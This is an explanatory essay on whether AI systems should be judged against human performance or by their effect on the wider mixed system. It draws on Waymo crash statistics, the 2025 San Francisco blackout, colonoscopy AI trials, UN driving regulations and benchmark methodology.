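# Should AI systems be judged against humans or against the mixed system they join?

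## The two comparisons and what each one counts

People judge the safety of AI systems in two main ways. They can compare a system with people and ask whether it does a given task with less harm. Or they can look at the whole setting the system joins, including the people and machines already there, and ask whether harm rises or falls after it arrives. Both questions come up wherever machines take on work that people also do, on roads, in financial markets and in hospitals. The two questions can have different answers, as they did in San Francisco.

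Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis in the city with nobody at the wheel. Against human drivers its cars do well. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four US cities between 2021 and 2024, and 35% fewer in San Francisco, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund.)

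On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency line, according to *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report by the local public broadcaster KQED. KQED puts Waymo's national fleet at about 3,000 cars, so the 1,500 may well be a count of stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

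Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how the delays happened. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a remote worker a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo adopted this precaution early on, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together, a queue built up, and cars waited in the road. Waymo's cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

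Almost none of this would show in a crash rate, because a car standing in a traffic lane has not hit anything, and a patient waiting for an ambulance may be nowhere near a Waymo. KQED reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, officials complained about blocked emergency vehicles, while Waymo cited 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. These claims don't contradict each other. It is harder to settle how much harm the stalled cars did. Waymo blames the outage itself for most of the gridlock, but checking that would require knowing how long the disabled cars obstructed traffic, which its representatives declined to tell the supervisors at the hearing.

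### Rates, exposure and who is in the count

A human benchmark is the rate of harm when people do the same task as a machine under similar conditions. For Waymo, it is the crash rate of human drivers in the same places and years. A mixed system is the set of people and machines whose actions affect one another, such as all the traffic in a city or all the traders in a market.

Both comparisons need a measure of exposure, the amount of activity over which one counts harm, such as miles driven or cases read. IIHS found 64 police-reportable crashes by Waymo cars in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, and 50 such crashes, supervised or not, at Waymo's former rival Cruise. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise's 50 is a lot, because federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang,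 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and so can include every company that files reports. However, this method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people.

Exposure matters for chatbots too. Safety benchmarks for language models often score how many of a fixed set of risky requests the model refuses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The failure rates, 2.2% and 4.9%, differ by a factor of about two. But requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the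 expected number of failures per query is about six times as high for them as for self-harm. This estimate still counts bad answers rather than the harm they cause, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

People in this debate confuse four quantities: how well a person does alone, how well a machine does alone, how well one person and one machine do together on the same task (a human-machine pair), and how well the whole population of people and machines does.

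In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software that detects possible polyps, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations when working alone and in 39.5% with the software. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which is not a significant change. Both groups used the same software, so a score for the software alone could not have shown how differently the pairs of doctor and software performed. A population-level comparison would count something different, perhaps every cancer in the country that doctors fail to catch in time, with or without software.

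*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and others showing that pursuing the most accurate model can leave a human-AI team worse off, because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do.

Several classifications of AI tests draw similar distinctions, but not all of them separate the pair from the population. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) has three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact, which correspond roughly to the machine alone, the pair and the population. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has only two categories. Its "model" evaluations look at a model's outputs, and its "contextual" evaluations cover both the pair and the population, from one user's behaviour to effects on other connected systems.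 Kulveit and colleagues do not consistently separate the two either. They propose testing teams of people and AI, and for most of the paper a team is something like a pair. But when they discuss driverless cars, which they agree need thorough tests on their own, the "human-AI system" becomes other drivers, fleet monitors and regulators.

"Mixed system" can therefore correctly mean either the pair or the whole population, since a pair is the smallest mixed system. But studying pairs does not show how a population behaves. For example, a trial of one doctor using one AI system cannot show what happens when hundreds of Waymo cars send requests to the same 70 remote workers (KQED's figure). Because the cars can call on those workers, Waymo's crash rate does not measure the performance of a machine alone.

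### The arithmetic

For a population of people and machines doing the same kind of work, the sum is short:

Total harm = (machine exposure × machine rate) + (human exposure × human rate)

A human benchmark compares the machine's error rate with the human rate, while a mixed-system test counts the total errors made by people and machines together. If the human rate stays the same and machines only replace work people were already doing, a machine with a lower rate will reduce the total, so the two tests agree. But the human rate can change, and machines can add work that people weren't doing before.

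In an example with invented numbers, human drivers in a region cover 1,000 million miles a year and have 4 crashes per million miles, or 4,000 crashes a year. Driverless cars then take over 100 million of those miles and have 1.3 crashes per million.

| | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes per million | Machine miles (millions) | Machine crashes per million | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
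| Before the machines | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0 | – | 4,000 |
| Machines replace 100 million miles | 900 | 4.0 | 100 | 1.3 | 3,730 |
| The same, and the human rate rises 7.5% | 900 | 4.3 | 100 | 1.3 | 4,000 |
| Human rate steady, but 67.5 million machine miles are new trips | 967.5 | 4.0 | 100 | 1.3 | 4,000 |

The simple replacement prevents 270 crashes. This is the direct effect, the change in harm on the tasks that the machine takes over. Suppose people drive a little worse around the new cars, and their rate rises from 4 to 4.3 crashes per million miles. Over 900 million miles this adds 270 crashes, which cancels the reduction. The added crashes are a spillover effect, a change in harm among the people and machines that the new machine did not replace. Spillovers can also reduce harm. If people's crash rate fell by 7.5% instead, the total reduction would double to 540 crashes.

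New trips can also cancel the saving. Suppose 67.5 million of the machine miles are trips that nobody would otherwise have made by car. The machines then replace only 32.5 million human miles, which saves about 88 crashes, and the new trips add about 88. The added crashes come from greater exposure, which is neither a direct effect nor a spillover effect as defined above. Whether this result is bad depends on what one cares about. Crashes per million miles have fallen to about 3.75, and people have made trips they wanted to make, but the total number of crashes is about the same.

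In every version of the example, the driverless car has 1.3 crashes per million miles, which is 67.5% below the original human benchmark. If we measure the benchmark again after the human rate has risen to 4.3, the car's rate is 70% below it, so a harmful spillover makes the car look slightly better.

The spillover needed to cancel the saving depends on the machines' share of the miles. If they drive a tenth of the miles, it is the 7.5% above. If they drive a hundredth, it is under 0.7%, or 27 crashes. If crashes occur independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of about 4,000 by some 63 in either direction, so detecting those 27 would take a study designed to separate spillovers from noise. In the IIHS data, Waymo drove roughly one mile for every 4,400 that people drove. At that share, a crash total for the region shows nothing useful about the cars, but a comparison of crash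 rates still can. This is a serious practical advantage of the human benchmark, whatever effects it misses.

Evidence from colonoscopy is split on whether the human rate changes when machines arrive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, which looked only at examinations done without software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced polyp-detection software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change of season or of patients could explain part of the drop. Pedersen and colleagues saw no such decline in Norway, where experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. But the trial was designed to detect a shift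 from 30% to 35%, a relative change of about 17%. It could easily have missed a relative change of 7.5%, which would be enough to cancel the whole saving in the driving example.

The example also simplifies by assigning each crash to one vehicle. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS figures, instead counts crash involvements, so a collision between two cars is counted once for each car. If a driverless car brakes hard and a human driver hits it from behind, the crash could be assigned to either vehicle. Assigning it to the driverless car raises the driverless crash rate, while assigning it to the human driver makes it look like a spillover. The total is the same either way, as long as the crash is counted only once.

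### What it means to predict harm

A test can accurately record how a system behaved and still give no useful warning of how it will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world, and that no pre-release test can anticipate every failure. One reason may be that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks in the survey by Yu and colleagues check only for predefined risks.

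Mixed-system tests deserve the same suspicion, because they look better in hindsight. After 20 December, anybody could see that a blackout would produce more requests than Waymo's remote staff could answer. To judge such a test fairly, we have to ask whether it would have given a worrying result on 19 December. The crash rate would not have. An estimate of how many cars would request help at once if a third of the signals failed might have, but only if somebody had thought to include a blackout of that size. Waymo's director of product management told the supervisors that the company already analyses demand for remote help in detail and adds staff to match, but requests still queued up during the blackout.

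A test also should not get credit for flagging every new machine as dangerous, since it would then have predicted the blackout along with many disasters that never happened. A test predicts a harm when someone who had its result at the time would have had warning of that harm before it occurred.

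## The case for comparing AI with human performance

The argument for the human benchmark starts with the idea that if a machine is going to do a job that a person does now, the harm it causes should be compared with the harm that person would have caused. A city that rejects driverless taxis, for example, usually gets taxis with human drivers instead. Waymo presents its own crash comparison as a measure of how its cars affect the status quo, and notes that researchers judged automatic emergency braking the same way.

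Some Waymo trips are new and replace no human driving, so the cars' effect on total crashes depends on how many of their miles people would otherwise have driven. At an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile, 100 Waymo miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 human miles, so the cars add crashes only if they replace fewer than 18 human miles for every 100 they drive. That is a wide margin for a taxi service, provided that people around the cars drive as they did before. Waymo argues that because its cars have over 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That calculation isn't quite right, because it measures the new miles against total driving instead of against Waymo's own miles.

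Data on human driving also already exists. Police record crashes and states estimate miles driven, which together give a local crash rate. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with a rate of 4 would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice as dangerous as those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police.

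The comparison between Waymo and human drivers is imperfect. Mileage data come as annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The vehicles also differ. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car with automatic emergency braking is safer than the older cars on the road even though its computer driver is worse than a person. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars did much better than the US average. Waymo's results don't show this pattern. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

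Outsiders can check a comparison between AI and human performance. Waymo publishes its miles by area and the identifiers of the crash reports it files with the government, so anyone can redo the calculation. A bad result can also be traced to a particular company. If one company's cars crash more often than human drivers do, the regulator knows whose permit to suspend. It would not know this from a 2% rise in a city's crashes during a wet year when three companies expanded. For now, these advantages are largely limited to Waymo, the only company that voluntarily publishes its mileage.

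### The cost of waiting

The last premise is that people die while regulators wait for stricter proof. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Kalra and Groves for the US policy research organisation RAND, was an early statement of it. They modelled road deaths under policies that allow automated cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Waiting for 75% or 90% saved no lives in the long term under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

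Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. If automated cars do a tenth of the driving in the region from the earlier example, which has 4,000 crashes a year, cars that are 10% safer than people prevent 40 crashes a year, and cars that are 75% safer prevent 300. If the better car is ten years away under either policy, early deployment will have prevented 400 more crashes than waiting by the time it arrives, and its total never falls below that of waiting.

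Waiting is better only if it brings the better car sooner. If early deployment goes badly and the public reaction delays the better car, each year of delay means 260 more crashes, because the better car would have prevented 300 and the existing one prevents only 40. A delay of about a year and a half would cancel the whole gain from deploying early. But early deployment could just as well bring the better car sooner, since cars on the road collect driving data. The case for waiting depends on which of these would happen, and arithmetic alone can't determine that.

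Events since 2017 have supported both sides. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, which Koopman and Widen note was far sooner than human fatality rates would predict. Cruise suspended operations after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. But Waymo continued, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and, by Waymo's count, had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. For serious injuries, that reduction is larger than the one Kalra and Groves treated as nearly perfect. The choice they posed between a slightly better car now and a far better one later is therefore mostly out of date for Waymo. The premise now bears on how fast a proven fleet should grow and how much evidence a newcomer should need.

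Kalra and Groves counted deaths, for which there is less evidence. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. If deaths occur at random, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At the human rate, that distance would produce three deaths on average, and the chance of none would be about 5%. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

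The best evidence that a machine beats people comes from letting it operate, so no company can have that evidence before it puts cars on the road. Britain's Department for Transport, in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), gives this as one reason for not setting a numerical safety target, because the crash figures would arrive after the minister had decided whether to authorise the vehicle. The first permit therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, which puts the premise about waiting in tension with the premise about checking.

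### Which human?

"Safer than a human" can mean safer than the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It can also mean safer than a careful and competent driver, the legal standard of someone attentive, skilled and law-abiding. Engineers sometimes compare the system with a computer model of an attentive driver instead.

Whether a car counts as safer than humans can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose that impaired and distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as attentive drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the attentive drivers' rate (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10). A car that is 10% safer than average passes Kalra and Groves's lowest bar but still crashes about 30% more often per mile than an attentive driver (0.9 × 1.45 ≈ 1.3).

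Whether such a car reduces harm depends on who switches to it. If drunk drivers do, their rate falls from 10 to 1.3, but if attentive drivers do, crashes go up. Taken strictly, the substitution argument requires a comparison with whoever would otherwise have driven that trip, which for a taxi is often a professional. Waymo says that no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes, so it uses the average driver instead.

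Missing data also make it hard to use the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. A police report may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or how many they drive sober and attentive. Without those mileages, researchers can't calculate a crash rate for either kind of driving.

Regulators have turned to driving behaviour instead. Britain's Department for Transport proposes the careful and competent standard, and would consider factors such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards and deals with other road users. It concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of the standard. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors would know what to look for, but they still wouldn't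 have a crash rate.

The department also expects that if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers, and overall road safety will improve. This may well be true, but the department is inferring how safe all traffic will be from how single vehicles behave, and critics of the human benchmark dispute that inference.

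Comparing the software with a modelled human driver avoids the mileage problem. Waymo calls its model NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers can put the model and the real software into the same simulated emergency and see whether each avoids the crash. The result depends on the reaction times they assume and the emergencies they pick.

An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 of 2021, used models of this sort for motorway systems that still need a human on standby. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models separate crashes the system must avoid from those that count as unpreventable. A machine with faster reactions might prevent some of the crashes classed as unpreventable, but a rule based on a human model doesn't require it to.

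### The UN regulations of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Their central requirement, which the Department for Transport quotes from the draft, is that the system be, "as a general concept", no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver".

The texts do not quantify this. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) says that a manufacturer must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and support it with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year.

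The words "general concept" can be interpreted in many ways. A proposed amendment to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no approach would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with different definitions of a competent and careful driver. This flexibility is understandable given the missing data, but it gives up much of what made the human benchmark attractive. Anyone with the crash and mileage data can recompute a crash rate, whereas judging a safety case requires access to it and then a debate about whether its definition of the driver is right.

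Neither text yet binds manufacturers everywhere. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth object within six months, it will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley says the United States almost certainly won't.

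### Crashes a car causes and crashes it is in

Under the January draft of the global regulation, as Sidley quotes it, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". It seems fair to count harm this way, so that if a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a driverless car, the car's maker does not have to answer for it.

Waymo's comparison counts every injury crash in which another road user or object makes contact with one of its cars on the road, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so counting these crashes favors neither side.

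Koopman and Widen explain that counting only at-fault crashes can hide danger. They imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The law blames the driver behind every time, so the fleet has a perfect record if only at-fault crashes count. If all crashes count, its record is twice as bad as a human driver's, which is closer to the truth. Fault counts also don't reflect defensive driving, where one driver avoids a crash that another was about to cause. Koopman and Widen want manufacturers' cars to beat human drivers on both measures. This seems right, because a low crash total could otherwise hide the fact that a car often breaks the rules while other drivers get out of its way.

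An involvement count captures some of the interaction between machines and people. If a driverless car stops in a lane and someone drives into it, the crash goes on its record. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, even those it had to report to the government. If a driver swerves around the stopped car and hits a cyclist, for example, the crash isn't counted. This exclusion is sound, because police data don't list vehicles that nobody touched, and including these crashes for Waymo alone would bias the result against it. But the human benchmark then misses some of the harm that a mixed-system test is meant to find.

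When a fleet's crash rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, the human rate it is compared with should also count vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo reports that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet whose cars were in crashes as often as everyone else's would have a rate of 3.3, and comparing that with 1.9 would make it look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

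### Human baselines for AI models

Researchers compare AI models with people in much the same way, by giving both the same tasks and scoring them by the same rules. But they have to collect the human results themselves, because there is no equivalent of police records for how often people get chemistry questions wrong.

The choice of human matters here too. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of very hard science questions. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, and skilled people from other fields 34%, even with access to the web. OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 39%. It was better than a clever outsider and much worse than a specialist, so a headline could truthfully have put it above or below "human level". (Newer models have passed both groups.)

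Driverless cars have a shorter record than human drivers, but when language models are compared with people, the human sample is often tiny. A model can attempt a task thousands of times, while people are slow and expensive to test. If 12 out of 20 people succeed at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the human success rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so a model that succeeds 75% of the time may or may not be better than people.

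Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for their paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about how models and people differ. The paper includes a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

Even a well-run baseline has to involve the right people. If a chatbot is going to replace a nurse on a telephone line, online workers answering medical questions are a poor stand-in for that nurse. If the chatbot's users would otherwise have asked nobody, it isn't substituting for a person, and the first premise of the argument fails.

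### Who bears the remaining risk

Average risk can fall even as some people's risk rises. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote a less fanciful case from Goodall, in which 1,000 fewer car occupants die and 100 more pedestrians do. The change saves 900 lives overall, but it makes people in cars safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk without their consent.

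The best reply is to repeat the comparison for each group. Waymo gives separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and crashes that injure each group are more than 80% below the human benchmark. The Department for Transport's draft principles say vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which presumably still permits a small increase. *Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes a tougher standard of roughly a tenfold improvement overall, with the machine doing no worse than people in any set of operating conditions. All these approaches keep a comparison with people or with existing risks, but repeat it for different groups or conditions. Koopman and Widen themselves regard beating human drivers as necessary, though not sufficient.

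This works for large groups that crash records identify, but less well for small ones. If human drivers would have injured three road workers over the fleet's total mileage, a fleet that injured none would be only weak evidence of an improvement. Koopman and Widen's list of people who might face more risk also includes those with darker skin and those who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. A crash database may not identify either group, so someone has to suspect the problem before they can test for it.

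They also object that a good average should not excuse negligence. A person who has saved a thousand lives is still responsible for killing someone, and they think the maker of a car that runs a red light should be held responsible too. A defender of the human benchmark can accept this and still keep the benchmark, because whether a fleet may operate and who pays for a particular crash are separate decisions, and only the first depends on the average.

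Another of Koopman and Widen's warnings is harder to address by breaking down the average crash rate. Forecasts from a crash rate usually assume that failures are random and independent. In 2024 they wrote that a large power cut affecting traffic signals, or a bad software update, could cause severe crashes in hundreds of cars at once, which is unlikely to happen with human drivers. In San Francisco the following year, a power cut did affect many cars at once, though they mostly stood still instead of crashing. Separate crash rates for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would have been no more useful than the overall rate for predicting this.

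## The case for measuring the whole system

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars mostly behaved as designed, but they caused trouble because so many of them requested help at once. This is an interaction failure, meaning harm that arises from how the parts of a system respond to each other even though each part works as designed. Engineers have studied such failures for decades, and the case for judging an AI system by its effect on the whole setting it joins comes largely from their work.

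### Safety as a property of a system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). As the spacecraft descended towards Mars, it unfolded its legs, and the movement produced false signals. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software followed its specification, interpreted the signals as a landing, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the craft crashed because nobody had allowed for how the legs would affect the software.

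Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which she calls "a system property, not a component property". Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison, and an operator who ignores the rulebook is unreliable but may prevent an accident. Making the parts more reliable therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safer.

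People are parts of these systems too. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The first officer, who normally checked them, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator light, and the undivided car deck let water spread freely. Leveson argues that the people who designed the ship, planned its schedule and ran it each made sensible decisions with the information they had. This example is less clear-cut than the lander because a crew member did fail to do his job, but the ship's design and routines were also at fault for letting his mistake contribute to the sinking.

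In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), Leveson still calls for a shift in focus from reliable components to safe system behaviour, now mainly because of software and autonomy. Her argument is strongest against testing a machine in isolation.

### The person and the machine as one unit

In the early 1980s Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied how people control complex machinery, proposed treating a person and a machine as a single "cognitive system". Such a system pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and adjust. In a passage that Flach quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017), they say a person is obviously such a system, a machine potentially is, and the two together definitely are.

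Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), imagined an expert program that proposes a solution, while its user supplies the data and then accepts or rejects the answer. The program's designers call it a success if its answers are usually right, but the user has to spot the wrong ones and is responsible for the outcome. Woods feared that users in this position would either reject everything or accept everything, and that the pair might do worse than the machine alone. He wanted designers to judge the pair's joint performance, which should be better than either could manage separately. A doctor using a diagnostic chatbot is in much the same position as the user of a 1980s expert system.

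*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) objects to comparing people with machines at all. Hollnagel and Dekker trace the comparison to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 proposed dividing tasks according to what each does better. They argue that such comparisons have always used machine standards, such as consistency, on which people look bad, and that human variability fills the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as it happens. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams with new monitoring equipment. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure on what staff came to call the "normal" screen. Testing the monitor alone would credit it with the technicians' work. The paper gives good reason to find out what people contribute before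 replacing them. But variability also causes mistakes, and because the paper relies on cases instead of rates, it doesn't show that the contribution usually outweighs them.

The two traditions agree that testing the parts separately is not enough, but they disagree on other points. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, says that Hollnagel's account of conventional safety engineering bears little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years.

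### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for a mixed-system test has five premises, which are easier to judge with invented examples.

**The harm an AI system does depends on where it is used.** Suppose a program that calculates drug doses makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions. In a hospital, a pharmacist catches 95% of these errors, so 1 in 20,000 prescriptions harms a patient. A rural clinic has no pharmacist, so the same program does 20 times as much harm per prescription there.

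A defender of the human benchmark can fairly reply that if doctors make 2 such errors per 1,000 and the pharmacist catches 95% of those too, the program halves the harm in both places. The surroundings change the comparison only when they treat people and machines differently. A pharmacist who reads a doctor's handwriting closely but trusts a printout might catch only 80% of the program's errors. Then 0.2 errors per 1,000 get through from the program and 0.1 from the doctors, so the program does twice the harm even though it makes half as many errors.

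**People change their behaviour around machines.** Suppose the driverless cars in a town always stop for pedestrians, and pedestrians come to count on it. Some start stepping into the road without looking, including in front of human drivers, who can't always stop in time. The extra injuries are a spillover effect. Spillover effects could also reduce injuries if people became more careful around machines.

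**Machines react to other machines.** Suppose ten hospitals use software to order a drug from a wholesaler that holds 200 boxes. Each program orders ten extra boxes if the wholesaler's stock falls below 100, which is a sensible precaution for a single hospital. One hospital has an outbreak and orders 105 boxes, leaving 95. The other nine programs then order 90 boxes between them, and the wholesaler has five left for the outbreak. A trial of one program against one human buyer might show only that the program's hospital runs out less often. Human buyers hoard too, so the programs' effect is any extra hoarding that results from their being faster or more alike.

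**Copies of one machine share faults.** A company runs 100 delivery vehicles, each of which breaks down on 1% of days, and it can tow five a day. If the breakdowns are independent, more than five vehicles break down on the same day about once in five years. If one software fault causes all the breakdowns, all 100 vehicles stop on one day in 100 and none stop on the other days. The average is one breakdown a day in both cases, so comparing average rates wouldn't reveal the difference. Koopman and Widen's warning about power cuts and software updates concerned such correlated failures, in which many copies of a machine fail at once from the same cause.

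A laboratory test that scores an AI system against a lone human doesn't show how other people respond to the system. If researchers give the dosing program and a doctor the same 1,000 written cases, the result will be the same whether or not a pharmacist trusts the program's printouts. A crash rate for self-driving cars on public roads does reflect some of the ways other drivers respond to the cars, but it leaves out crashes in which another driver hits a pedestrian.

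These premises show that a machine can beat a person on a task and still raise the total harm, but not how often this happens or whether anyone could measure it in practice. The argument gives a reason to look for such effects and not to treat a good solo score as proof that there are none.

### From a model's output to its effects

Weidinger and colleagues apply this argument to generative AI in three layers, using misinformation as an example. They credit Leveson's work for the shift in focus from components to systems.

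At the capability layer, researchers test how often a model makes false statements. At the human interaction layer, they test whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the media, which depend partly on whether institutions such as fact-checkers exist. Researchers can also see effects at this layer that are too small to find in one person's conversations. They can also see what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which ideas and creative work become more alike because many people rely on the same systems.

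Researchers can test the three layers in any order or all at once. The layers also blend into one another. For example, if a model works worse for one group of users, the problem may first appear in a study of individuals and later as a disadvantage for the whole group.

A bad result when a model is tested alone need not mean harm when people use it. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's falsehoods may do no damage if users consistently notice and reject them. It also cites work by Lee and colleagues, who found that models that did better in non-interactive tests did not always do better when people used them. But the paper warns that results for one person using one model are hard to extend to a society.

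Most of the safety tests that Weidinger and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 were at the capability layer, and tests at the other two layers were rare. One reason is that some systemic effects only appear once many people use a model. Before that, researchers have to rely on forecasts or experience with similar technologies, so testing at the systemic layer is weakest when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

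### Two checkers

For a human-machine pair, some of the argument comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a person and an AI system both look for hazards, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same hazards, they jointly miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general:

Share both miss = share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

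Testing the AI alone measures its miss rate across all hazards, but the formula requires its miss rate on the hazards the person overlooks. The calculation also assumes the person works as carefully as before and acts on every correct warning. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Person and AI each miss 10% when working alone | Hazards the pair misses, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
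| Errors are independent | 10 |
| AI misses half of the hazards that the person misses | 50 |
| Both miss the same hazards | 100 |
| Errors are independent, but the person relaxes and now misses 30% | 30 |
| Errors are independent, but the person ignores half of the warnings about hazards they missed | 55 |
| Person stops checking and relies on the AI | 100 |

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should measure how often people and AI make the same errors, and whether people act on the AI's warnings. The paper responds to a test of laboratory safety by Zhou and colleagues, who judged current models unsafe to use in laboratories because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour imagines a researcher who spots 80% of hazards working with an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 6% of hazards, compared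 with 20% for the researcher alone. Requiring the AI to reach a pass mark on its own could therefore rule out a system that makes the laboratory much safer.

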